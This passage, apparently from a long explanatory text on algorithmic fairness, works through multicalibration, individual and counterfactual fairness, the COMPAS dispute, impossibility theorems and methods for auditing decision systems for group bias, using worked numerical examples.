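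A more serious weakness is that a tool can be calibrated while ignoring differences within a group. Suppose the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. A tool that gives everyone their group's base rate as a score is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.4 it would flag all of group A and none of group B.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed multicalibration to prevent this. It requires a score to be calibrated for every group in a large collection *C*, which can include overlapping groups such as "women under 30 with a steady job". If *p<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s true probability of the outcome, then for every group in *C* and every score *s*,

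| average of *p<sub>i</sub>* among members of the group who score *s* − *s* | ≤ *α*,

where *α* is a small permitted error. (The full definition exempts a small share of each group.) Suppose that 300 people in a poor community of 1,000 would repay a loan. Of the 250 with steady jobs, 225 would repay, and of the other 750, only 75 would. A score of 0.3 for everybody is calibrated for the community as a whole, but multicalibration with job status in *C* requires about 0.9 for people with steady jobs and 0.1 for the rest. It therefore answers a complaint from creditworthy people whom a lender has lumped together with their neighbours.

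Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that developers can adjust any existing predictor to satisfy multicalibration with almost no loss of accuracy, although the computation may be slow if *C* is very large. But multicalibration can protect only people who can be distinguished using the available data. A lender that knew only which community applicants came from could not identify those with steady jobs. Multicalibration also does not correct a bad label. If the American health-care tool had been multicalibrated for cost, it would still have predicted cost rather than illness.

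### What the statistics leave out

All the group criteria above use only the outcomes, the groups and the tool's flags or scores. Hardt and colleagues showed that this information is not always enough to distinguish a suspicious system from a more defensible one. In one scenario, a score combines an applicant's financial record with a feature, such as the languages spoken at home, that indicates the applicant's group but has no other bearing on repayment. In the other, the score is based only on wealth, which directly affects repayment but is unevenly distributed between groups. Only the first score looks like racial profiling, but the researchers constructed the scenarios so that outcomes, groups and scores had the same statistical relationship in both. Any test that uses only these three things must therefore give the same result for both scores.

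Access to the features solves the problem only if someone also makes assumptions about what they mean or what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using their criteria to find possible unfairness that needs investigation, not to prove that a system is fair or unfair.

### Individual fairness and who counts as similar

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. The corresponding complaint is "someone just like me got a better result". *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects it with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Formally, for every two people *x* and *y*,

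*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

*M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities with which the system makes each possible decision about *x*. *D* measures how much these probabilities differ between the two people, and *d* measures how different the people are for the purpose of the decision. For a yes-or-no decision, *D* can be the difference in the chance of a yes. If *d* is 0.1 for two loan applicants and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

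An ordinary threshold violates individual fairness. Amsterdam's model, for example, gave different labels to applications that scored just above and just below 0.56, however alike they were. To satisfy individual fairness, a system must change its decisions gradually as applications differ, which means deciding borderline cases partly by lottery. Treating everyone identically would also satisfy the rule, so Dwork and colleagues look for the system that best serves the decision-maker's goals among those that obey it.

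The definition does little to limit differences in treatment between people who are not similar. Dwork and colleagues describe a minority that makes up 10% of the population, and a low-credit category that contains 90% of the minority and an equal number of other people. In a population of 1,000, the category would contain 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the 900 others. A lender that wants to avoid the minority could show a hostile advertisement to everyone in the category. This would drive away 90% of the minority and 10% of everyone else while treating similar people alike.

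Choosing *d* is harder, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a natural choice is the difference between two people's true probabilities of the outcome. But nobody knows these probabilities, and using them assumes that the outcome is the right one to predict.

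De Raaij also mentions asking randomly chosen people how similar various pairs seem and training a model on their answers, but the model could easily learn their prejudices too. An alternative definition, envy-freeness, avoids measuring similarity by requiring that nobody would prefer another person's chances to their own. This can work for advertisements, because people want to see different ones. It is useless for loans, because almost every applicant wants one, so they would all have to get the same chance.

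People who disagree about justice can therefore accept the same formula but disagree about *d*, the measure of how similar two people are. For example, Dwork and colleagues discuss the view that test scores understate the potential of students who had fewer opportunities. On that view, a university should regard the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest from other groups, even if their scores are lower. An opponent of affirmative action would say that people with different scores are not similar.

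### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness concerns a different complaint: "you would have treated me better if I had been white". Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a system as fair to a person if its decision would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For someone in group A with features *x*, this means that

P(*F*<sub>*G*←A</sub>(*U*) = *f* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = P(*F*<sub>*G*←B</sub>(*U*) = *f* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A)

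for every possible decision *f*. *U* stands for background factors that the protected trait does not cause, and the arrow means "set the group to". Both sides describe the same person, who really belongs to group A.

The calculation requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that specify how the trait and the background factors produce each feature. It has three steps:

1. Use the person's actual features and group to infer their background factors.
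2. Change the group in the equations.
3. Recalculate the features and the decision.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red, *X*, equals *G* + *U*, where *G* is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and *U* is aggressiveness. A driver with *G* = 1 and *X* = 3 must have *U* = 2, so *X* would have been 2 if *G* had been 0. An insurer that bases its price on *X* would have charged this driver less if *G* had been 0, which is unfair by this definition. An insurer that bases its price on *U* would have charged the same. It needs to know the driver's race to calculate *U*, so this is another case in which withholding the trait makes a system less fair.

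The researchers also tested the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used all the data and 0.894 for one that omitted race and sex. For two counterfactually fair models it was 0.929 and 0.918, around 5% or 6% higher than for the model that used all the data. This increase seems modest, but to build the fair models the researchers had to assume that race and sex distort test scores and grades but do not affect students' underlying ability or knowledge. They also believed that the first-year grades were biased, so a larger error in predicting them is not necessarily a defect.

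Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", because many sets of equations fit the same data, including experimental results. They recommend treating causal models as provisional.

Counterfactual fairness also overlooks accuracy, because a system that ignores every fact about a person satisfies it. Its relation to demographic parity is disputed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) responds to a paper that called the two basically the same. In simple cases, a counterfactually fair system does satisfy demographic parity, because if its decisions depend only on background factors that have the same distribution in every group, flag rates will be equal. But a system with equal flag rates may not be counterfactually fair. It could discriminate against half the members of a group and favour the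 other half, and the two effects would cancel out in the group's overall flag rate.

### What it means to change race "alone"

Courts asked counterfactual questions about discrimination before computer scientists did. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes an American employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. It is hard to decide what "everything else" includes.

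Suppose a hiring tool rejects a Black applicant because she attended a poorly funded school in a segregated neighbourhood. One way to test the tool for bias is to change only the race the employer perceives, for example by putting a different name on the application. Her school stays the same, so the tool rejects her again and appears fair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most researchers in causal inference define the effect of race this way, as the effect of perceived race. Another way is to imagine that she had been white from birth. She might then have grown up elsewhere and attended a better school, and the tool might have accepted her. Kusner and colleagues' definition takes this second approach, because it holds constant only what race does not cause.

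The choice between these interpretations is partly moral. Changing only perceived race leaves out disadvantages that arose before the application. Changing race from birth holds the employer responsible for inequalities it did not create, and requires guesses about how the applicant's life would have gone. Some researchers modify counterfactual fairness so that a decision may depend on certain consequences of race but not others, and somebody then has to decide which are acceptable.

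Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual approach is mistaken because it treats race as something that could vary between otherwise identical people. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes a similar argument about causal diagrams that include sex. On this view, social relations and meanings make up categories such as race and sex, so these categories are not separate causes whose effects researchers can isolate. For example, living in a segregated neighbourhood may be part of what it is to be Black in a particular society rather than an effect of being Black. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so justifying the charge requires an account of what the category is and a moral theory of what is fair.

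Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making all of them together is not. Experiments that change the names on job applications make one of these changes, to perceived race. This is a good reason to accept such experiments as evidence, since an employer whose decision depends on a name has something to explain, whatever race is. It is a weaker defence of their definition of fairness, because someone still has to decide whether the applicant's school should change along with her name, and that depends on what employers owe to people whom others have already disadvantaged.

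## Why the definitions conflict, and how to choose among them

In most real cases, an organisation cannot satisfy several of these definitions at once. Researchers worked out why during a public dispute over a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black people. Its reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants, treating a score of 5 or more as a flag. The rates below are calculated from those counts.

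| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, which made the tool, analysed the same data. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Northpointe pointed out that roughly six in ten flagged people in each group had a new arrest, so a flag was about equally reliable for both.

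Both calculations were right, but as in Amsterdam, the two rates have different denominators. ProPublica's rate is a share of the defendants with no new arrest (1,795 Black and 1,488 White), and Northpointe's is a share of the flagged defendants (2,174 Black and 854 White).

The gap in false positives does not depend on ProPublica's choice of threshold, which some critics thought too low. The gap grew to about three to one when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as flags. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain it either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found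 a mistake in the dataset that had inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%, but the mistake affects the positive predictive values and hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates.

A more serious weakness is that the data record arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people with no new arrest must have reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, every rate in the table could mislead.

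### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings were connected. Let FPR, FNR and PPV be the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value for a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of the *pN* people who have the outcome, which gives *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives. It also flags a share FPR of the other (1 − *p*)*N* people, which gives (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR false positives.

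By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two counts gives

(1 − *p*) × FPR / [*p* × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and therefore

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This is true of any tool that flags people, because it follows from the definitions alone. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the earlier example of a tool that assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, PPV was 80% and FNR was 20% in both, while the base rates were 50% and 20%:

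- Group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 20%
- Group B: (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 5%

The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of its flags there correct, but the tool would then miss 80% of the people in group A who have the outcome. Or the developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, but the tool would then wrongly flag 160 people in group B instead of 40, and only half of its flags there would be correct. Chouldechova calculated the effect of the first option for COMPAS, which would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to give Black defendants the same false positive rate and PPV as White defendants.

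The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, but they differed in Broward County. It also disappears if the tool produces no false positives, because PPV is then 100% and FPR is zero in both groups, but the tool used there did produce some.

The equation shows that some gap was unavoidable, but that does not excuse the particular gap ProPublica found. With equal PPV and equal FNR, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times that for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders. Miconi adds that COMPAS flagged more Black defendants than reoffended (58.8% versus 51.4%) and fewer White defendants than reoffended (34.8% versus 39.3%). He warns against using the mathematics to cover up obvious injustices.

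### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. The two balance conditions require both groups to have the same average score among people with the outcome, and the same average score among people without it.

Calibration adds another constraint. Because each calibrated score matches the share of people who have the outcome, adding up all the scores in a group gives the number of people who have it. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate:

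*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*.

For base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, this gives two equations:

- 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5
- 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2

The first equation gives *x* = 1 − *y*. Substituting this into the second gives 0.6*y* = 0, so *y* = 0 and *x* = 1. The same happens with any two different base rates. Everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone without it must score 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three fairness conditions but is useless.

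The proof holds regardless of where the scores come from, so getting rid of COMPAS would not have removed the conflict. Raghavan (2024) emphasises in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that a judge who estimates risk without a computer faces the same conflict.

### Settling for fewer criteria, or for near-equality

The theorems rule out certain combinations of criteria. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) worked out which combinations remain possible among seven criteria for tools that flag people: demographic parity and equality of the false positive rate, the false negative rate, PPV, the share of unflagged people who have the outcome, overall accuracy, and the ratio of false negatives to false positives. When base rates differ, a tool can satisfy any two of these criteria together, but only 5 of the 35 sets of three and no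 set of four.

The tool in the two-group example satisfies one of the five, because its false negative rate, PPV and ratio of the two kinds of error are the same in both groups. Another of the five, demographic parity with equal false positive and false negative rates, is possible only if the flags are essentially random. "Possible" here means only that the numbers are consistent, not that anyone could build a useful tool with them.

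Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that organisations rarely need exact equality. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that two groups could have, with every rate rounded to a whole percentage. Allowing gaps of up to ten percentage points raised the number of acceptable combinations from 3,640 to 199,314. They conclude that with a tolerance of five points, many solutions exist if the base rates differ by less than 20 points. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, for example, a tool could have a PPV of 65% for Black defendants and 60% for White ones, false negative rates of 55% and 50%, and false positive rates of 26% and 22%.

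*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites this work as evidence that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice, but the evidence from real data is weaker than the citation suggests. Bell and colleagues searched five datasets for sets of people a tool could select while keeping all three rates nearly equal. For Ukrainian mathematics exams, where the base rates for girls and boys were 30.9% and 31.3%, they found such a set at every size they tried. For Ukrainian language exams, they found none, even though the base rates of 4.3% and 10.7% were only about six points apart. Such sets are harder to find when base rates are far from 50%, so the 20-point rule is unreliable.

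Their search also used the true outcomes to choose people, so it showed that a fair selection existed, but not that a model could find it without knowing the outcomes in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to satisfying all three of their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. A tolerance of five percentage points is fairly loose by this standard. If each group contains 100,000 people without the outcome, the tool can wrongly flag up to 5,000 more people in one group than in the other.

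### Choosing by how the data arose

If an organisation has to choose, it could ask why the groups differ in its data. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person would have received the same decision in a different group. They prove that this is equivalent to a different group criterion in each of three situations:

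| Source of the distortion | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Group affects how the outcome is recorded | Police catch more offenders of one race, although both races offend equally | Demographic parity |
| Group and outcome affect who is in the data | Richer people and people with a disease have more laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
| Group and other features affect who is in the data | A bank has records only of its own customers, who chose it partly because of their group and finances | Calibration |

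The first match is the simple case described earlier, in which a tool that uses only information unaffected by race flags both groups at the same rate.

Anthis and Veitch tested the idea on American income data, adding an artificial protected trait and then deliberately distorting the data. When they distorted the recorded outcomes, an ordinary model was right 82.8% of the time on the distorted data and a counterfactually fair model 77.0%. On the undistorted data, the fair model did better, with 82.0% against 80.3%. A fair model can therefore seem less accurate because it is tested against faulty records.

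People who disagree about fairness often also disagree about what causes the differences between groups. Demographic parity would be the right standard for COMPAS if the 12-point difference between Black and White defendants came entirely from policing, but the equivalence would no longer hold if some of it came from real differences in offending, for example because of poverty. Arrest records are not enough to determine the cause, because they leave out the offences that police never solved. Anthis and Veitch acknowledge that their proofs assume there is no real causal link between the trait and the outcome, and they do not try to resolve what it would mean for a defendant to have been White.

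### One threshold for everyone

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of unfairness. As Raghavan summarises their view, a decision-maker should weigh the costs and benefits of each decision. In a simple case, this means setting the level of risk at which, for example, detention becomes worthwhile, and applying that threshold to everyone.

Suppose the scores are exactly right and the tool flags everyone above 0.5. Group A has 80 people with a risk of 0.7 and 20 with a risk of 0.3, and group B has 20 and 80. In group A, 38 people do not have the outcome, and the tool flags 24 of them (63%). In group B, 62 people do not have it, and the tool flags 6 of them (10%). The false positive rates differ even though any two people with the same risk receive the same decision. The difference comes from how many people in each group are far above or below the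 threshold, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call the problem of infra-marginality. Equalising the rates would usually require a different threshold for each group, so a court might detain one person and release another with the same risk.

This is a strong argument if the scores measure true risk, but nobody knows true risk. COMPAS predicts arrests, so if police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a Black and a White defendant with the same score are not equally likely to reoffend. The American health-care tool had the same weakness, since it applied one threshold to everyone but scored patients by cost rather than illness. Calibrated scores can also be crude, as when a lender judges every applicant by the average of their community. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that calibration is not enough on its own.

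A high-risk rating from COMPAS corresponded to different rearrest rates for men and women. According to ProPublica, 61% of men rated high-risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Is calibration the only requirement?

In 2021, the philosopher Brian Hedden defended a stronger claim, that calibration is the only one of the statistical criteria that matters to fairness. In his main argument, people each hold a coin and are sorted into two rooms at random. Every coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. A tool uses the chance on the label as its score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

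Suppose that room A contains 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while room B contains 10 with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land as expected, each room produces ten heads and ten tails:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong predictions of heads | 3 | 4 |
| Heads that the tool missed | 1 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
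| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictions are the best anyone could make, and a person's prediction would not change if they moved to the other room, so it is hard to see how the predictions could be unfair to room B. Yet the tool satisfies only calibration and fails every criterion in the table, including the one that Northpointe relied on. Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, so unequal base rates do not explain these failures. The tool could satisfy the balance conditions as well, but only by ignoring some of the information in room A's labels. That would be levelling down, since it would make predictions worse for room A without improving them for room B.

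The example shows that a fair tool can have unequal error rates. Its implications are less clear for real systems, where nobody can read a person's risk from a label. A developer chooses which information to collect, and that information may predict well for one group and badly for another. Hardt and colleagues argued for equal error rates partly because requiring them gives organisations a reason to gather better data about everyone. Nothing could make the coins in room B easier to predict, but a lender with a high error rate for Black applicants may have uninformative records of them that it could improve.

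Hedden's example of the rooms also leaves out history and consequences. According to Raghavan, Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on whether one group ends up worse off. Hedden can reply that a policy can be harmful without involving an unfair prediction. That seems correct, but his conclusion is then narrower than it first appears, because a court has to justify the policy as well as the prediction.

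### The case for error rates

Deborah Hellman uses this difference between predictions and policies to defend error rates. According to Raghavan, she argues that calibration concerns what people should believe, whereas fairness concerns what they do. She recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives because it can show how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among White defendants. This looks as if the court was more willing to detain Black people by mistake.

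But the ratio of false positives to false negatives, like the false positive rate, can differ between groups even when the decision-maker treats equal risks equally. In the example with a single threshold of 0.5, it is 24 to 6 in group A and 6 to 24 in group B. Equal ratios also don't rule out other complaints. In the two-group example, the tool makes one false positive for every false negative in both groups, but people without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Hellman presents an unequal ratio as a potential sign of unfairness, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

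Chouldechova argues that unequal error rates can lead to unequal penalties. If a flag means a longer penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and White people who do not reoffend is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the length of the extra penalty. For example, if flagged defendants spent 12 months in custody and everyone else went free, then with COMPAS's error rates, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend an average of 5.4 months in custody, and White defendants with no new arrest 2.8 months. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro describes the disadvantaged group as "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

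A defender of the single threshold could accept these figures and still deny that different thresholds are the remedy. But the court would have to justify the extra months, and the reliability of its flags does not justify them. Raghavan reports that some researchers therefore propose that developers make the scores as accurate as possible and decision-makers then decide how far to use them to promote equality. The conflict would remain, but the people responsible for the policy would have to settle it openly.

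### Asking the public

Since experts disagree, some researchers have asked non-experts what they consider fair. Raghavan cites experiments by Megha Srivastava and colleagues. In their 2019 study, demographic parity matched participants' judgements best. Chouldechova, however, considers demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Other researchers have built tools that let designers explore the trade-offs and see which compromise best fits their values.

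Such studies can show which explanations the public will accept, but a majority vote is a weak basis for choosing a definition of fairness. Arvind Narayanan has observed that different criteria suit different people, such as judges and defendants. Most survey participants will never be defendants, and the people affected by most of the errors may be a small minority of the sample.

### Changing the base rates, or the purpose of prediction

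Both theorems depend on unequal base rates, which are not fixed. If one group has more arrests because police patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily, or because its members have less access to work and housing, a government can change those conditions. Ben Green calls for "substantive algorithmic fairness", which means identifying the inequality and possible reforms before considering whether an algorithm would help. He argues that this approach offers a way to avoid the impossibility results.

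A court can also change how it responds to a high-risk flag. Sandra Mayson argues that courts should not confuse high risk with blame, and should treat it as a sign that someone needs support. American federal courts already have a risk tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which is meant to guide supervision and efforts to reduce reoffending. Its error rates may still differ between groups, but wrongly offering someone help does much less damage than wrongly detaining them. False negatives then become the more important error, because they leave people without help they needed.

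Others would stop using prediction in some settings. Bernard Harcourt argues that punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they are likely to do. Opponents of a risk tool for Philadelphia's bail system told the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that no technical method could reconcile the competing measures of fairness. They were right, but a judge who estimates the risk personally can't reconcile them either. Their argument therefore counts against any use of predicted risk in bail decisions, and gives no reason to prefer a judge's predictions to a tool's.

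These reforms address the source of the conflict more directly than choosing a different statistic would, but they are slow and politically contested. Raghavan doubts that private companies have the expertise or incentive to carry them out. Meanwhile, a court that bases bail on risk still has to decide which errors to accept and for whom.

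## Testing a decision system for bias

Once an organisation has decided which errors matter most, an auditor can measure how a system distributes them across groups. The calculation is simple, but getting the right data and knowing how far to trust the result are harder.

The auditor first has to specify which decision to test and at what threshold. The decision may be the tool's flag or the final decision a person makes after seeing the flag. The threshold can change the result considerably, as ProPublica found with COMPAS. An audit should test at the threshold the organisation uses, and at nearby ones in case somebody changes it.

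### Estimating who belongs to which group

Many organisations do not record race. American lenders generally may not collect it except for mortgages, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the usual formula. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is

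P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ<sub>*r*′</sub> P(*r*′ | *s*) P(*g* | *r*′).

P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race *r*, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of all members of race *r* who live in the area. The denominator adds up the product of these two shares for every race. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are White, and an area is home to 0.3% of the country's Black people and 0.1% of its White people. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is 0.5 × 0.003 / (0.5 × 0.003 + 0.5 × 0.001), or 75%.

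*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) explains that BISG assumes that, among people of the same race, a surname gives no information about where someone lives. The assumption is false wherever relatives live near each other.

Xin and colleagues tested a version of the method that also uses first names. Their data covered 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had reported their race. Of the people the method labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. Of the voters who had reported being Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as White.

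The researchers then matched voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. By reported race, the average premium was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Putting some voters in the wrong group should shrink such a gap, and Xin and colleagues calculated that this alone would have reduced it to $1.71. But the gap by estimated race was $3.42, because the errors also depended on location. The method is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas, where premiums were higher. Estimated race can therefore hide a disparity or exaggerate it. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that such estimates generally cannot determine the true disparity on their own, so an auditor who relies on them should report a range of possible disparities.

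### Combinations of groups

A system can pass a test for every group singly and still treat some combinations of groups badly. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and a tool selects these numbers:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 | 50 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White applicants | 50 | 30 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both races | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | |

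The tool satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, but it selects 30% of Black women and 50% of Black men. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns and colleagues called this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

Auditors can't check every combination of protected traits, because ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and most will contain very few people. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is computationally equivalent to the machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy data slightly better than chance. This problem is hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms often solve it. An auditor can therefore train a second model to predict the tool's decisions from protected traits alone. If the second model succeeds, its learned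 rule describes a subgroup that the tool treats differently.

The researchers measure a violation by multiplying the gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so a gap of 20 percentage points for 5% of people counts the same as a gap of two points for 50%. This weighting prevents false alarms from tiny samples, but it permits severe treatment of a small minority. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which standard methods for making models fairer often satisfied a criterion for single groups but violated it for intersections of those groups.

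### The four-fifths rule and chance

American enforcement agencies have long used a rule of thumb to check hiring for disparate impact, the legal term for an unjustified burden that a neutral practice places on a protected group. They treat it as a sign of disparate impact if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B, the ratio is 42/60 = 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the employer fails this test.

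The ratio does not depend on how many people applied, but the strength of the evidence does. To compare the gap with what chance could produce, an auditor divides it by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>)].

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two selection rates, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for all applicants, 51%. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

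- With 50 applicants per group (30 and 21 selected), *z* = 0.18/0.100 = 1.8, which is not significant.
- With 500 per group (300 and 210 selected), *z* = 0.18/0.0316 = 5.7, which chance would almost never produce.

The smaller result is compatible with anything from a 37-point advantage for group A to a one-point advantage for group B, so it does not show that the employer is fair. An employer can also pass the four-fifths rule when the gap is clearly real. Selection rates of 60% and 50% give a ratio of 0.83, but with 500 applicants per group, *z* is 3.2.

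Testing many groups makes false positives more likely. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real differences exist, the chance that at least one will appear significant is 64%. Auditors can require stronger evidence for each comparison, but they will then miss more real differences.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

An organisation can calculate selection rates without knowing who was suitable, but it needs that information to calculate error rates. Its own decisions often determine whether the information exists. For example, a bank sees repayment only from people who received a loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

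Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups and approves 80 from group A and 40 from group B. In both groups, 90% of the borrowers repay, so the lender's records show no difference in repayment rates. But applicants want to know how often the lender rejects people who would have repaid, and the records don't show this. If 10 of the 60 rejected applicants in group B would have repaid, the lender rejected 10 of the group's 46 creditworthy applicants, or 22%. If 50 would have repaid, it rejected 50 of 86, or 58%.

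A lender can learn how often the applicants it rejects would have repaid by approving a small random sample of them, although some will default. If strict and lenient loan officers receive similar applications, an auditor can also estimate this from the repayment records of the extra borrowers whom the lenient officers approve. That comparison provides no data on applicants whom both kinds of officer would reject.

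Even a complete set of outcomes may record the wrong thing, as costs did in the American health-care tool and arrests did for COMPAS. Calculating error rates cannot detect this, so an auditor has to ask how each outcome came to be recorded.

### Face recognition

Face recognition is easier to test, because testers can photograph volunteers and know whether two pictures show the same person. In the best-known early audit, Gender Shades (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate for any of the programs was 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. Those programs are now old, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them.

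In 2019, the US standards institute NIST found that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites one algorithm that wrongly matched pairs of photographs 0.1% of the time for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for White men. The association, a trade group, points out that all these rates are low, but errors add up when a police search compares one photograph with many. If each comparison had a 0.1% chance of a false match, a search through 10,000 photographs of Black women would produce about ten.

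NIST continues to test new algorithms in *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table dates from March 2025. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons produce a false match, then compares the best and worst groups by region of birth, age and sex. It explains that missed matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, and can occur when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, so better cameras would not remove those differences. One possible cause is training data that contained too few faces from a group.

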